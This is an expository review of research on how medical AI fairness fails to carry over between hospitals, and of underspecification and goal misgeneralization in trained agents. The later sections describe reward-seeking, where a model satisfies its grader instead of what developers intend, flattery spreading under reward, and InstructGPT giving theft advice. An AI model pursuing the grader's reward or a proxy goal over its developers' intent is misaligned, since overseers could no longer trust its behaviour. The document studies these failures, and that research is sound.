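To explain the Colombian result, the researchers drew a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. In their graph, age and sex influence which condition a patient has, and all three influence the photographs. They then tested whether each variable's distribution still differed between the two countries after adjusting for its causes.

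Age and sex have no causes in the graph, so a direct comparison was enough. The median patient age was 40 in the United States and 44 in Colombia, and the ratio of women to men was about the same.

An older population will have different conditions even if nothing else has changed, so Schrouff and colleagues weighted the patients to give both countries the same mix of ages and sexes. They based the weights on the output of a classifier trained to guess a patient's country from age and sex. They then compared how common each of the 27 categories of condition was in the two countries, and three differed significantly, even after a correction for the number of tests.

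Because photographs contain too many numbers to compare one by one, the researchers reduced each case to the output of a model that predicts the condition. They then weighted the cases to even out age, sex and condition, but the outputs still differed between the countries. The records show one difference directly. Among older women with seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, the median case had three photographs in the United States and five in Colombia.

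The shift was compound because the population, the skin conditions and the images had all changed, and none of the requirements for a fairness measure to stay the same was met. A change in how common each disease was could not alone explain the new gap. Among patients with seborrhoeic keratosis, the pattern of accuracy by age also differed between the countries, although this comparison included few patients.

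Schrouff and colleagues checked the procedure by comparing random samples of the US data with each other. It raised false alarms about 5 percent of the time, as it should. When they removed some of the younger acne patients from one sample, the tests detected the changes in age and conditions but found no change in the images.

But a non-significant result may only mean there were too few cases, so the procedure can provide evidence that something has shifted, but not that it has stayed the same. It also can't separate a real difference in disease from a difference in labelling, such as the use of biopsies to confirm some of the Australian diagnoses. And the results depend on the graph, which leaves out symptoms and medical history because the Colombian records didn't contain them.

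More varied training data barely changed the age gap in Colombia. Schrouff and colleagues added the Australian cases to the US ones, which roughly doubled the training set. Counting only the model's first guess, the gap was 11.4 points, compared with 11.5 without the extra cases. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (2025) describes a model that predicts prolonged opioid use, which researchers tested at the US Veterans Health Administration. Retraining improved its overall performance, but disparities persisted for Hispanic patients, patients with earlier opioid exposure and patients with other severe illnesses.

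### Enforcing fairness in intensive care

The skin model was fair in the United States without any special effort. In a second task, Schrouff and colleagues studied what happens when a developer finds a fairness gap and removes it. They used records from a Boston hospital to predict, from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care, whether the stay would exceed three days. The source data came from 17,641 patients in general medical, surgical and trauma units, and the target data from 10,442 patients in two cardiac units of the same hospital.

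Before any correction, accuracy differed between age groups by about 7 points in both settings, but the model underserved patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and favoured them in the cardiac ones. Comparing only the sizes of the two gaps would have missed this reversal.

The researchers then adjusted the model's predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units. This reduced the equalized odds gap there to about 0.00001 and the accuracy gap from 7 points to 0.8. The same adjustment made the model less fair in the cardiac units, where it raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4 points.

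This probably happened because the adjustment compensated each age group for the errors the model made in the general units. Where the model already favoured the middle-aged, extra help for them would widen the gap. Schrouff and colleagues trace the shift to the reason for admission, which the model had no access to. People admitted with heart trouble are older, more often male, and have different illnesses and treatments from other intensive care patients. Like severity in the earlier example, the reason for admission is an omitted variable, and a correction that ignores it can be exact in one unit and harmful in another.

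### Accuracy and fairness in 3,456 X-ray models

Two tasks are weak evidence for any general claim. For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients (age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings of each method and three random starting points. Some of the training methods aim to improve fairness, either by giving more weight to certain groups or by removing demographic information from the model's internal features. The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from Stanford, Bethesda, Alicante in Spain, and Hanoi.

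The fairness gap here is the difference between groups in the share of ill patients the model missed. Overall performance is measured by the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

The fairness methods worked well in Boston. Standard models for detecting an enlarged heart had miss rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and patients aged 80 to 100. The better methods closed that gap with little loss of AUROC.

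Yang and colleagues then checked, for each of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, whether the models that did better in Boston also did better elsewhere. For AUROC, the correlation was high in all 16. For the fairness gap, it ranged from 0.98 (fluid around the lungs, by age) to −0.50 (collapsed lung, by sex and race). It was negative in five combinations and positive but below 0.5 in another three. Where it was negative, a hospital that picked one of the models that were fairest in Boston would have tended to get one of the less fair models for its own patients.

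A high correlation means that the models' ranking stayed much the same, but their performance can still change. Some of the contrast may also come from the choice of measures. The AUROC depends only on the order of the patients' scores, while the rate of missed disease depends on the cut-off for calling a patient ill. If a new scanner lowers every score by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same but the model misses more disease.

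In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) reviewed six studies of CT and MRI models and found this pattern. In outside tests, the area under the curve (the same measure as AUROC) fell by a median of only about 0.03, but specificity, the share of healthy patients whom a model correctly clears, fell by as much as 24 points. In the worst case, a model detected about 85 percent of neck fractures in both settings, but its specificity fell from 94 to 70 percent among older trauma patients.

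Overall accuracy can reveal little about a model's errors. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (Kumar and Rose, 2026) tested an existing guideline equation that estimates a heart failure patient's risk of dying in hospital. On Stanford records from 2021 to 2024, the equation's accuracy was between 93 and 96 percent because most patients survive. It identified none of the deaths in any racial or ethnic group, so its true positive rates were equal across groups, at zero. A small fairness gap in a new hospital is good news only if the underlying error rates are also acceptable.

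Still, the choice of measures can't fully explain the contrast, because Schrouff and colleagues measured both performance and fairness by accuracy. Overall accuracy fell from 89 percent to 79 percent in Colombia, but it fell much more among older patients. More recent results are similar. *FairGen* (2026) describes a generator of synthetic medical images for training fairer classifiers. On three outside datasets, accuracy remained competitive with other methods, but fairness improved on only some measures.

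### Where a new gap comes from

Yang and colleagues give an identity that splits the gap in a new setting into its sources. Write e₁ and e₂ for the two groups' error rates in the source, and e₁′ and e₂′ for their error rates in the target. Then

e₁′ − e₂′ = (e₁ − e₂) + (e₁′ − e₁) − (e₂′ − e₂)

The gap in the target equals the gap in the source, plus the change in group 1's error rate, minus the change in group 2's. This is algebra, so it holds for any model and any shift.

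In the skin data, for example, the error rate rose by 18.9 points for the oldest patients and by 6.7 for the youngest, a difference of 12.2. The gap between these two groups was already 0.7 points in the United States, so it reached 12.9 in Colombia. About 95 percent of the Colombian gap therefore came from the unequal effect of the move, and eliminating the US gap would barely have reduced it.

Yang and colleagues apply the identity to a model that sorts X-rays into those with and without signs of disease. They trained it at Stanford and tested it in Boston. A false positive here is an ill patient whose X-ray is classified as showing no disease. After the move, the false positive rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving it 3.2 points higher for women than for men.

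The published paper and its preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), both give the starting gap as −0.1 points. If that figure is women's rate minus men's, the identity gives −0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.0, not the reported 3.2. A starting gap of +0.1 does give 3.2. Rounding is unlikely to explain the difference, so the printed figure is probably men's rate minus women's. This doesn't affect the conclusion, since the starting gap was not significantly different from zero whichever sign it has. But the identity works only if the groups are subtracted in the same order throughout.

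The identity also helps explain why fairness carries over less reliably than accuracy. A shift that adds 5 points of error to both groups lowers accuracy by 5 points without changing the gap. But if the shift adds 5 points to one group and takes 5 points off another of equal size, the gap changes by 10 points while accuracy stays the same. A model's gap in the source predicts its gap in the target only if the last two terms nearly cancel, or if their difference is similar for all the models being compared. Once fairness training has brought many models' source gaps close to zero, almost all the variation in their target gaps comes from the last two terms, which nobody can calculate without labelled cases from the target.

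### Choosing a model without data from the new hospital

A developer often has to choose a model before collecting any such cases. Yang and colleagues tested eight rules for choosing from source data alone, after excluding models whose AUROC was more than 5 percent below the best standard model's. They applied each rule in 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and patient grouping, and compared the chosen model's fairness gap with the smallest gap of any model in that combination.

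On average, picking the model that encoded the least demographic information worked better than the obvious rule of picking the model with the smallest gap in the source. To measure encoding, the researchers froze each model and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's age, race or sex from the model's internal features. A less accurate classifier meant that the model encoded less. Among the training methods, DANN had the smallest average gaps elsewhere. It trains a model's features so that a second network cannot tell the groups apart.

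Yang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, which are correlations in the training data with no clinical basis. Suppose that older patients at the source hospital more often have enlarged hearts. A model can then score well partly by giving a higher score to any X-ray that looks like an older patient's, which makes it miss more disease in younger patients. Fairness training might close the gap between age groups at the source hospital by removing the shortcut, or by leaving it in place and adding other errors that happen to offset it. If the model still uses the shortcut, those errors no longer offset it at a hospital where age and heart disease are related differently. A model that can't infer patients' ages doesn't depend on errors offsetting each other in this way.

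This account fits the data from Boston, where models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger fairness gaps. Yang and colleagues report correlations between 0.59 and 0.82, but they did not directly test whether balanced errors became unbalanced at the new hospitals.

They also report a P value below 10⁻⁹³ for the advantage of low encoding over a small source gap. Their test could not produce a value below about 10⁻²⁴ from two sets of 42 results. They presumably ran it on the 1,000 random resamples they had drawn, in which case drawing more would have lowered the P value without adding evidence. Many of the 42 combinations also share a hospital, so the results are not independent. The average did favour low encoding, but with far less certainty than the P value suggests.

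Studies from 2025 and 2026 narrow the advice considerably. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that removing demographic information cannot improve performance when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. A well-trained standard model encodes demographic information only if it helps to predict the recorded outcomes, so removing it makes those predictions less accurate. Removal can improve performance only when the information stops being useful in the target data.

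To see when this happens, Jones and colleagues trained models on medical images in 660 runs. They biased one group's training data by dropping cases, altering the images or corrupting the labels, then tested the models on unbiased data. Removing group information clearly helped the disadvantaged group only when the images had been altered and group membership was easy to infer from them. When membership was hard to infer, removal made the model less accurate for both groups. Sex and race are particularly easy to infer from chest X-rays, so Yang and colleagues tested removal where it was most likely to help.

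In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) object to the goal of making a model's internal features have the same distribution in every group. A model with such features must satisfy demographic parity, meaning that it predicts disease at the same rate in every group, even where disease is more common in one. In the earlier clinic, where 10 percent of younger patients and 30 percent of older ones were ill, the two groups' error rates would then add up to at least 20 percentage points, however clear the images were.

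A weaker version is to give the features the same distribution across groups among ill patients, and the same among healthy ones. This leads to equalized odds, and both still hold if only prevalence changes. In one comparison on census data, the full version raised the equalized odds gap from 0.28 to 0.40, while the weaker version lowered it to 0.08. But the weaker version also hides real differences in severity between groups.

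This seems to contradict the success of DANN, which aims to remove the information completely. But Parikh and colleagues found that most well-known methods fail to remove the information they target, and they attribute the benefits in earlier studies to that failure. If they are right, the X-ray results favour models that encode somewhat less of this information, and would not extend to a model that encodes none. This is still a conjecture, because Parikh and colleagues did not test their own models at a new hospital.

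Even within one hospital, the link between encoding and unfairness does not always hold. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) built disease classifiers on different layers of Rad-DINO, a large model pretrained on chest X-rays. The early layers encoded race most weakly but produced the largest gaps between groups, although a classifier could still predict race from those layers with an AUROC of about 0.87. The study used a single dataset, so it did not test transfer, and it measured gaps in AUROC, whereas Yang and colleagues had used rates of missed disease. Its results are still a good reason to measure the gap directly rather than infer it from low encoding. At most, low encoding is a reasonable basis for choosing between otherwise similar chest X-ray models.

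### The limits of archived records

Many of the groups that matter most are too small for any of these comparisons. The X-ray study's count of 42 combinations is correct only if it includes every task and grouping that each outside dataset allows. One such combination is collapsed lung by age in the Hanoi data, which have about 44 cases of collapsed lung among 6,354 images. If the condition were equally common at all ages, about two of those cases would be in patients over 80. With two cases, the rate of missed disease can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent.

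Only the Boston and Stanford datasets record race, so half of the 16 fairness correlations, including the −0.50, compare Boston with Stanford alone.

Kumar and Rose's most recent Stanford data covered more than 37,000 hospital stays, but only 142 were by American Indian or Alaska Native patients. At the group's death rate of 6 percent, that is about nine deaths, so missing one more lowers a model's detection rate by 11 percentage points. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026), a paper on rare findings in chest X-rays, recommends that any claim about fairness state the number of cases, the uncertainty and the rule that turns scores into decisions.

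When a group has few records, developers sometimes give those records extra weight, repeat them or generate synthetic ones. Kumar and Rose tried all three with models that predict heart failure deaths. They trained the models on either Boston records or earlier Stanford ones, then tested them on the recent Stanford data. None of the methods consistently raised the AUROC within groups. With extra weight or repetition, one type of Boston-trained model detected up to 3 percentage points more of the deaths in some groups, but the gain vanished when the researchers chose the cut-off to maximise accuracy. Other combinations produced larger gains, up to 15 points for some groups in one Stanford-trained model. The benefit depended on the type of model, the cut-off and the hospital, so, like fairness itself, it did not transfer reliably.

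The data are also retrospective, because researchers ran finished models on old records and no doctor acted on the results. In practice, doctors may overrule a model more often for some patients than for others, and a new tool may change who gets an X-ray. Either could widen or narrow a gap between groups. Suleman and colleagues found no prospective clinical use in any of the six studies they reviewed.

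The explanations are less certain than the measurements. The wider age gap in Colombia doesn't depend on any causal graph, but the account of which parts of the data shifted relies on graphs that Schrouff and colleagues describe as simplified and purely illustrative. The two studies also don't show how often fairness fails in hospitals generally, because they used datasets that happened to be available, and Schrouff and colleagues chose two cases in which fairness had failed.

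A better estimate would need many more teams to test fairness at a second site, and few do. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviews 78 studies of models that identify standard views in pregnancy scans. Only 27 tested a model on data from an outside centre, and only 11 compared accuracy across groups of mothers. Five of those 11 found significant gaps of more than 5 points. None of the 78 set a limit in advance for an acceptable gap.

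## Training experiments: systems that pass the same test and differ outside it

When a model fails at a new hospital, researchers have to reconstruct the cause from old records. In a training experiment, they can set the cause by training a system several times and varying one thing. Such experiments have produced models that score similarly on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere, and systems that keep their skills in a new setting but use them toward the wrong goal. Most of these systems are small, and researchers disagree about how far the results apply to large ones in real use.

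### One training procedure, many models

In the standard epidemic model, infections at first grow exponentially at rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes the disease on and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. If the observed growth rate is 0.2 per day, β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits the case counts, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. But the first pair implies that 30 percent of the population will be infected at once at the peak, and the second implies less than 5 percent. While almost everyone is still susceptible, more case counts won't help to choose between them.

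D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early cases and got peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the starting value of D. They use this example to introduce underspecification, where one training procedure can return many models that score equally on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

Underspecification differs from a conflict between the training data and the task. An example of such a conflict comes from doctors who draw ink marks around skin lesions that they judge to be cancerous, as some do. The doctor may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so a model has to use the ink to predict the recorded diagnoses as well as possible. It will then do worse on photographs without ink. The highest-scoring model is therefore the wrong one, and every well-trained copy should have the same defect. In an underspecified problem, at least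 one of the highest-scoring models also behaves properly, but nothing in the procedure favours it over the others, so the copies should differ from one another.

D'Amour and colleagues retrained models on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. They checked that the copies scored nearly the same on held-out data, then ran stress tests on them. Across 50 copies of an image classifier, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, where accuracy averaged only 20 percent. In another case, two copies of a model that grades eye scans gave similar probabilities for every camera type in the training data but clearly different ones for a new camera type.

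The fairness results vary in strength. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that identifies skin conditions and compared their accuracy on patients of each skin type. Some copies would have looked less fair than others, but small groups produce noisier scores, so they shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation chance alone would create. Chance could explain the variation for three of the four types they examined. For type IV, with 798 cases, the P value was 0.03. Four independent comparisons would produce at least one value that low by chance about 11 percent of the time, and D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory.

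The evidence on gendered language is much better. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. D'Amour and colleagues trained it five times from scratch on the same text, then fine-tuned each version 20 times on each of two tasks. The tasks were rating how similar two sentences are and working out whom a pronoun refers to.

The stress tests measured whether the models relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. For sentence similarity, the researchers had a model rate how similar "a woman is walking" is to "a doctor is walking", then replaced "a woman" with "a man" and compared the two ratings. They repeated this for many jobs and checked how closely the differences in ratings correlated with the share of women in each job in the United States. A model that did not associate gender with jobs would show no correlation.

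| | Score on the task, 100 copies | Correlation with the share of women in each job |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.87 to 0.90 (agreement with human ratings) | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Pronouns | 96.0% to 96.5% (accuracy) | 0.26 to 0.51 |

So copies that scored nearly the same on the task ranged from weak to strong reliance on gender. Earlier research had found correlations between 0.31 and 0.55 on the pronoun test across quite different types of model, so the seed mattered about as much as the design. A copy's task score also only weakly predicted its reliance on gender (rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08).

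A model can be accurate without strong stereotypes, so a developer with a suitable stress test could train several copies and keep the one that does best on it. But the results of an audit apply only to the copy that was audited. If a company checks one model for bias and then releases a retrained version, the results may not hold for the new version, even if its held-out score is the same.

A genetic example more closely resembles moving a model between hospitals. Many genetic variants fall into clusters of near-duplicates, so a model that predicts eye pressure from a person's genes can use any one variant from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 such models, each using a different selection of variants. The models performed about equally well on British patients, but their performance varied far more on patients whom the database classed as "non-British". The rank correlation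 between the models' performance in the two groups was 0.135.

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) found the same looseness in clinical models, and a way to reduce it, in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*. They used records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer to predict ten-year survival. Two models trained on the same data produced different curves relating cancer stage to survival. Clinicians expect survival to fall steadily as the stage rises when everything else is equal, but neither curve did. The two models were of different types, so their disagreement wasn't due purely to chance. The researchers then surveyed clinicians about which factors should only ever raise or only ever lower survival, and built the answers into the training. Performance did not suffer. Evidently a model could fit the data and meet the clinicians' requirements, but the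 clinicians had to state those requirements first.

### Definitions of goal misgeneralization

In reinforcement learning, a system (usually called an agent) takes actions in an environment, and training adjusts it to earn more of a numerical reward. In a new environment, the agent may act incompetently, or it may keep acting skilfully but towards something other than that reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the second outcome its first experimental demonstrations and a formal definition. An agent trained on a reward R misgeneralizes its goal if, in a new environment, it earns little of R because it acts capably as though it were optimizing some other reward R′. To separate this from incompetence, the definition compares two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes:

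p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · prior(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · prior(d)

Here p_agt is the probability of the path if the agent pursues some goal, averaged over all the goals it might have. The path's probability under a "device", a fixed rule that turns observations into moves without any goal, is p_dev. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low and p_agt is, on average, larger than p_dev.

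Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a small grid with scripted paths. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent with a goal had produced a path leading efficiently to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random. This calculation is infeasible in larger environments, so researchers infer the goal from the agent's behavior.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the definition to any learning system and added a condition. In the new setting, the system must be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little more tuning or a suitable prompt would get it to do the task well, but its behaviour must fit some other goal instead of the intended one. They note that the system doesn't have to represent a goal internally or want anything.

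Suppose an agent is supposed to collect a coin but runs skillfully past it, and the coin sits on a ledge that the agent could reach only after extensive retraining. This would be goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, but the extra condition in Shah and colleagues' definition makes it a failure of capability. The cases that meet Shah and colleagues' definition are the hardest to catch by testing skills, because any such system would pass a test of whether it can do the task.

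### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on versions of the game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Software generated the levels (100,000 in the standard set-up), so memorising a route would not have worked.

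The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and went to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned almost the same average reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that it picked up coins only by accident.

Running right and getting the coin had earned the same reward on every training level. Running right was therefore a proxy, an aim that matches the intended one in training but can differ from it elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for this failure. Training has to be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy has to match the reward in training but not in the new environment. Both conditions are easy to meet in complicated tasks. They aren't sufficient, because the agent might still have learned to go for the coin.

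This is underspecification too, since a coin-seeking agent would have scored just as well in training. The BERT models differed from one another, but Langosco and colleagues report the same behaviour across several random seeds, presumably because running right was easier to learn. Retraining with new seeds can therefore reveal underspecification, but agreement among the retrained models doesn't show that the training data determined the behaviour, since the models may all share a bias towards the same proxy.

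It is also hard to tell exactly which proxy an agent has learned. This agent could have learned to run right or to head for the wall at the end. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far. But the training method also uses a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Someone who inspected only the critic would have wrongly concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall.

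In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the developers wanted. If they wanted the agent to find yellow things, it generalized correctly. Colour and shape always appeared together in training, so nothing in the training showed which one the developers intended.

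Shah and colleagues describe an agent that did not correct itself even though it received evidence that it was losing. In a three-dimensional world, the agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. During training, a partner who knew the right order sometimes appeared, and the agent learned to follow. The researchers then substituted a partner who took a wrong order. The agent kept following, although each wrong sphere brought a negative reward and its input included its past reward. It scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. The agent came from earlier research on how agents learn from one another, so it had not been built to fail.

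In a third case, the agent's own success changed its environment. The agent was rewarded for collecting apples in a world with monsters, and it could pick up shields for protection. Shah and colleagues trained one version on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and then ran it for 200 steps. Trained agents had often destroyed all the monsters by about step 25, which made shields useless, but this version kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps had experienced periods without monsters during training, and they went back to collecting apples.

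### How much variety training needs

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues removed most of the problem by placing the coin at random in only 2 percent of the training levels (2,000 of 100,000). The agents were then far more likely to go for the coin in the test. Running right often earned nothing in those 2,000 levels, and evidently that was enough for the agents to learn to pursue the coin. More randomization helped further. Similarly, when Shah and colleagues scattered the coins over the last fifth of each level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

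Varying the goal's position helped less in mazes than in the coin game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always somewhere in a region around the upper right corner. They expected that slight variation would be enough to stop the agents from relying on the corner, but the agents kept relying on it until the region was quite large. A possible explanation is that the mistake matters less in a maze. An agent that heads for the corner takes only a few extra steps if the cheese is close by, whereas one that runs past a coin in the middle of a level may lose the whole reward. If so, a few training examples in which the proxy fails badly are more useful than many in which it is slightly off. Neither team tested this directly.

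The length of training also matters. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) follows an agent trained in mazes where the cheese is in the top left corner in about a third of cases and can be anywhere in the others. The agent first moves up and left indiscriminately, then heads for the top left region, going through the cheese if it is on the way, and only later heads straight for the cheese. Although the training data contained many counterexamples throughout, a developer who stopped training early would have had an agent with the wrong aim.

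In all these experiments, the researchers knew which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues consider identifying such features the main difficulty with using more varied training data as a remedy, because every training set holds many things constant without anyone noticing. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, it might keep booking tables even after she asked for video calls. Before 2020, few developers would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data.

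### Whether the experiments are too contrived

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) called the known examples of goal misgeneralization "sparse, open to interpretation, and not in themselves harmful". She left open whether the failure would never matter much or would appear only in more goal-directed systems than existed then. Shah and colleagues had already acknowledged that, because they designed many of their examples to fail, the examples provide little information about how likely the failure is in practice.

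The objection is right about frequency. The CoinRun agent failed so often because the researchers put every coin at the right-hand end. Estimating how often deployed systems misgeneralize would require a representative sample of deployments and a way to recognise the failure in each.

Experiments are good at establishing causes, and the case of InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI released in 2022, shows why that is valuable. InstructGPT gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store, although OpenAI had trained it to be harmless as well as helpful. Shah and colleagues offer two explanations. Training may have included few harmful requests, so that the model learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be goal misgeneralization. Or the people who rated its answers, who had been told to put helpfulness first, may have preferred such advice, in which case the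 model did what its training rewarded. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on harmful questions had been inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues left the question open. The cause is clear in CoinRun because the researchers could move the coin and change nothing else.

There have been more examples since 2023. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes. Some learned to pursue one object, such as a red cross, and others to pursue one and then another. They then tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects, including objects with colours and shapes that had never appeared in training.

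The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young scored the objects for each agent using three-quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 90 percent of the time. This figure measures the consistency of an agent's preferences, not how well anyone can predict them from its training. Brown and Young built a separate model for that.

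In that model, an agent's score for an object is the sum of the values of its features, and training on an object raises those values until the object's score reaches a certain level. A simplified example, with a level of 4 and gains split equally between colour and shape, shows how an early goal can outlast a later one:

| | Red | Black | Cross | Score of red cross | Score of black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
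| After training on red crosses | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| After further training on black crosses | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Black crosses start the second stage at 2 because of their shape, so training adds only 2 more points. One of these again goes to the shape, so red crosses gain a point too. The model therefore predicts that the agent will usually go for the red cross when it later has to choose between the two, even though its most recent training was entirely on black ones. A test with one black cross per maze would not reveal this preference.

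The real agents showed both effects. Values from the first stage persisted, and a feature shared by both goals hindered the learning of new ones. The full model has 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages predicted them almost as well, so order seems to have mattered less than which goals the agent was trained on.

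Brown and Young thus answer the complaint that the examples are anecdotes, but their experiments are still toys. All the agents were tested in small mazes, and each training sequence had only one random seed. Their results also differ from those of the gem experiment. Shape generally counted for more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent chose a matching colour over a matching shape, although both teams used convolutional networks and the same training algorithm. Researchers can't yet say in general which of two visible features a maze agent will follow, so they are some way from predicting the aims of a large language model.

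*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) moved to language models, in an even more artificial set-up. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer as either of two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. After this, the model responded as each character about half the time and got 40 percent of the questions right under either label. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, but only on questions labelled A. Accuracy rose to 63 percent on those questions and fell to zero on the same questions labelled B.

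The explanation is that training changed which character the model expressed and left the characters themselves alone. Barzdukas and colleagues write the model's behaviour as a weighted mixture of fixed policies,

π = w₁π₁ + w₂π₂ + …

and prove that, if training adjusts only the weights, every policy that earns less than the highest reward eventually disappears. If several policies tie for the highest reward, any difference between their starting weights grows. The reward gives no grounds for choosing among the tied policies, so whichever began with a small advantage gains on the rest. This may be one way in which the accidents of initialization turn into lasting differences between models, although real training changes the policies as well as the weights.

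Another version of the experiment tested the practice of retraining a model on its latest tasks. The researchers labelled questions by year and planted policies that answer up to a certain year and refuse afterwards. They then trained the model on questions from 2025, followed by questions from 2026. Each round repaired performance on that year's questions, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. Barzdukas and colleagues describe their constructions as existence proofs. Because they planted the failures themselves, the results do not show whether ordinary training would create such policies.

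### Seeking the reward itself

Developers can vary CoinRun's training levels so that the coin is not always at the right-hand end, but they can't separate the coin from the reward, because the reward is defined by the coin. An agent that pursued whatever earned reward would therefore do well on every training level that anyone could design. This possibility is more realistic for large language models than for agents in CoinRun, because language models are trained on text about how developers train and grade models like them.

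Recent theory asks when training would favour such a strategy. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In its simplest form, for selection in proportion to reward, it is

change in average trait = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

Suppose a model writes 100 replies, of which 50 earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. A flattering tone appears in 30 of the rewarded replies and 20 of the others. The covariance between tone and reward is 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, and dividing it by the average reward of 0.5 gives 0.1. This is the increase in the share of flattering replies, from 50 to 60 percent, if only the rewarded replies are kept. The share rises even if flattery did nothing to earn the reward. The paper demonstrates this with a simple simulated policy. Traits that correlated with quality spread although the reward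 did not depend on them, and traits with a negative correlation declined. A trait that no action displayed could not spread.

Training in CoinRun reinforced running right because it correlated with reward, and varying the levels weakens that correlation. For reward-seeking, variety may have the opposite effect. If an agent trains in a hundred environments that each have their own shortcut, it practices each shortcut only about a hundredth of the time, but it can practice working out what the grader rewards in all of them. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy mathematical model, therefore predicts that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it was rare to begin with. If that is right, varying the training environments, which worked in CoinRun, could encourage a proxy that is harder to detect.

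Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that pleases its grader and a model that does what its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. It cites the CoinRun agent as a famous case of right outputs for wrong reasons. The researchers further trained models on invented documents in which what the grader rewards conflicts with what users or developers want. They then measured how often the models did what the grader rewards and how often they did what users or developers want.

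The documents must attribute different tastes to the grader and the users, because otherwise the model's choice does not show which of them it is trying to satisfy. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the example of a model trained on documents saying that its grader likes a particular way of writing loops in code. If the model starts to write loops that way, it may be trying to satisfy the grader, or it may have inferred that users would like the same thing.

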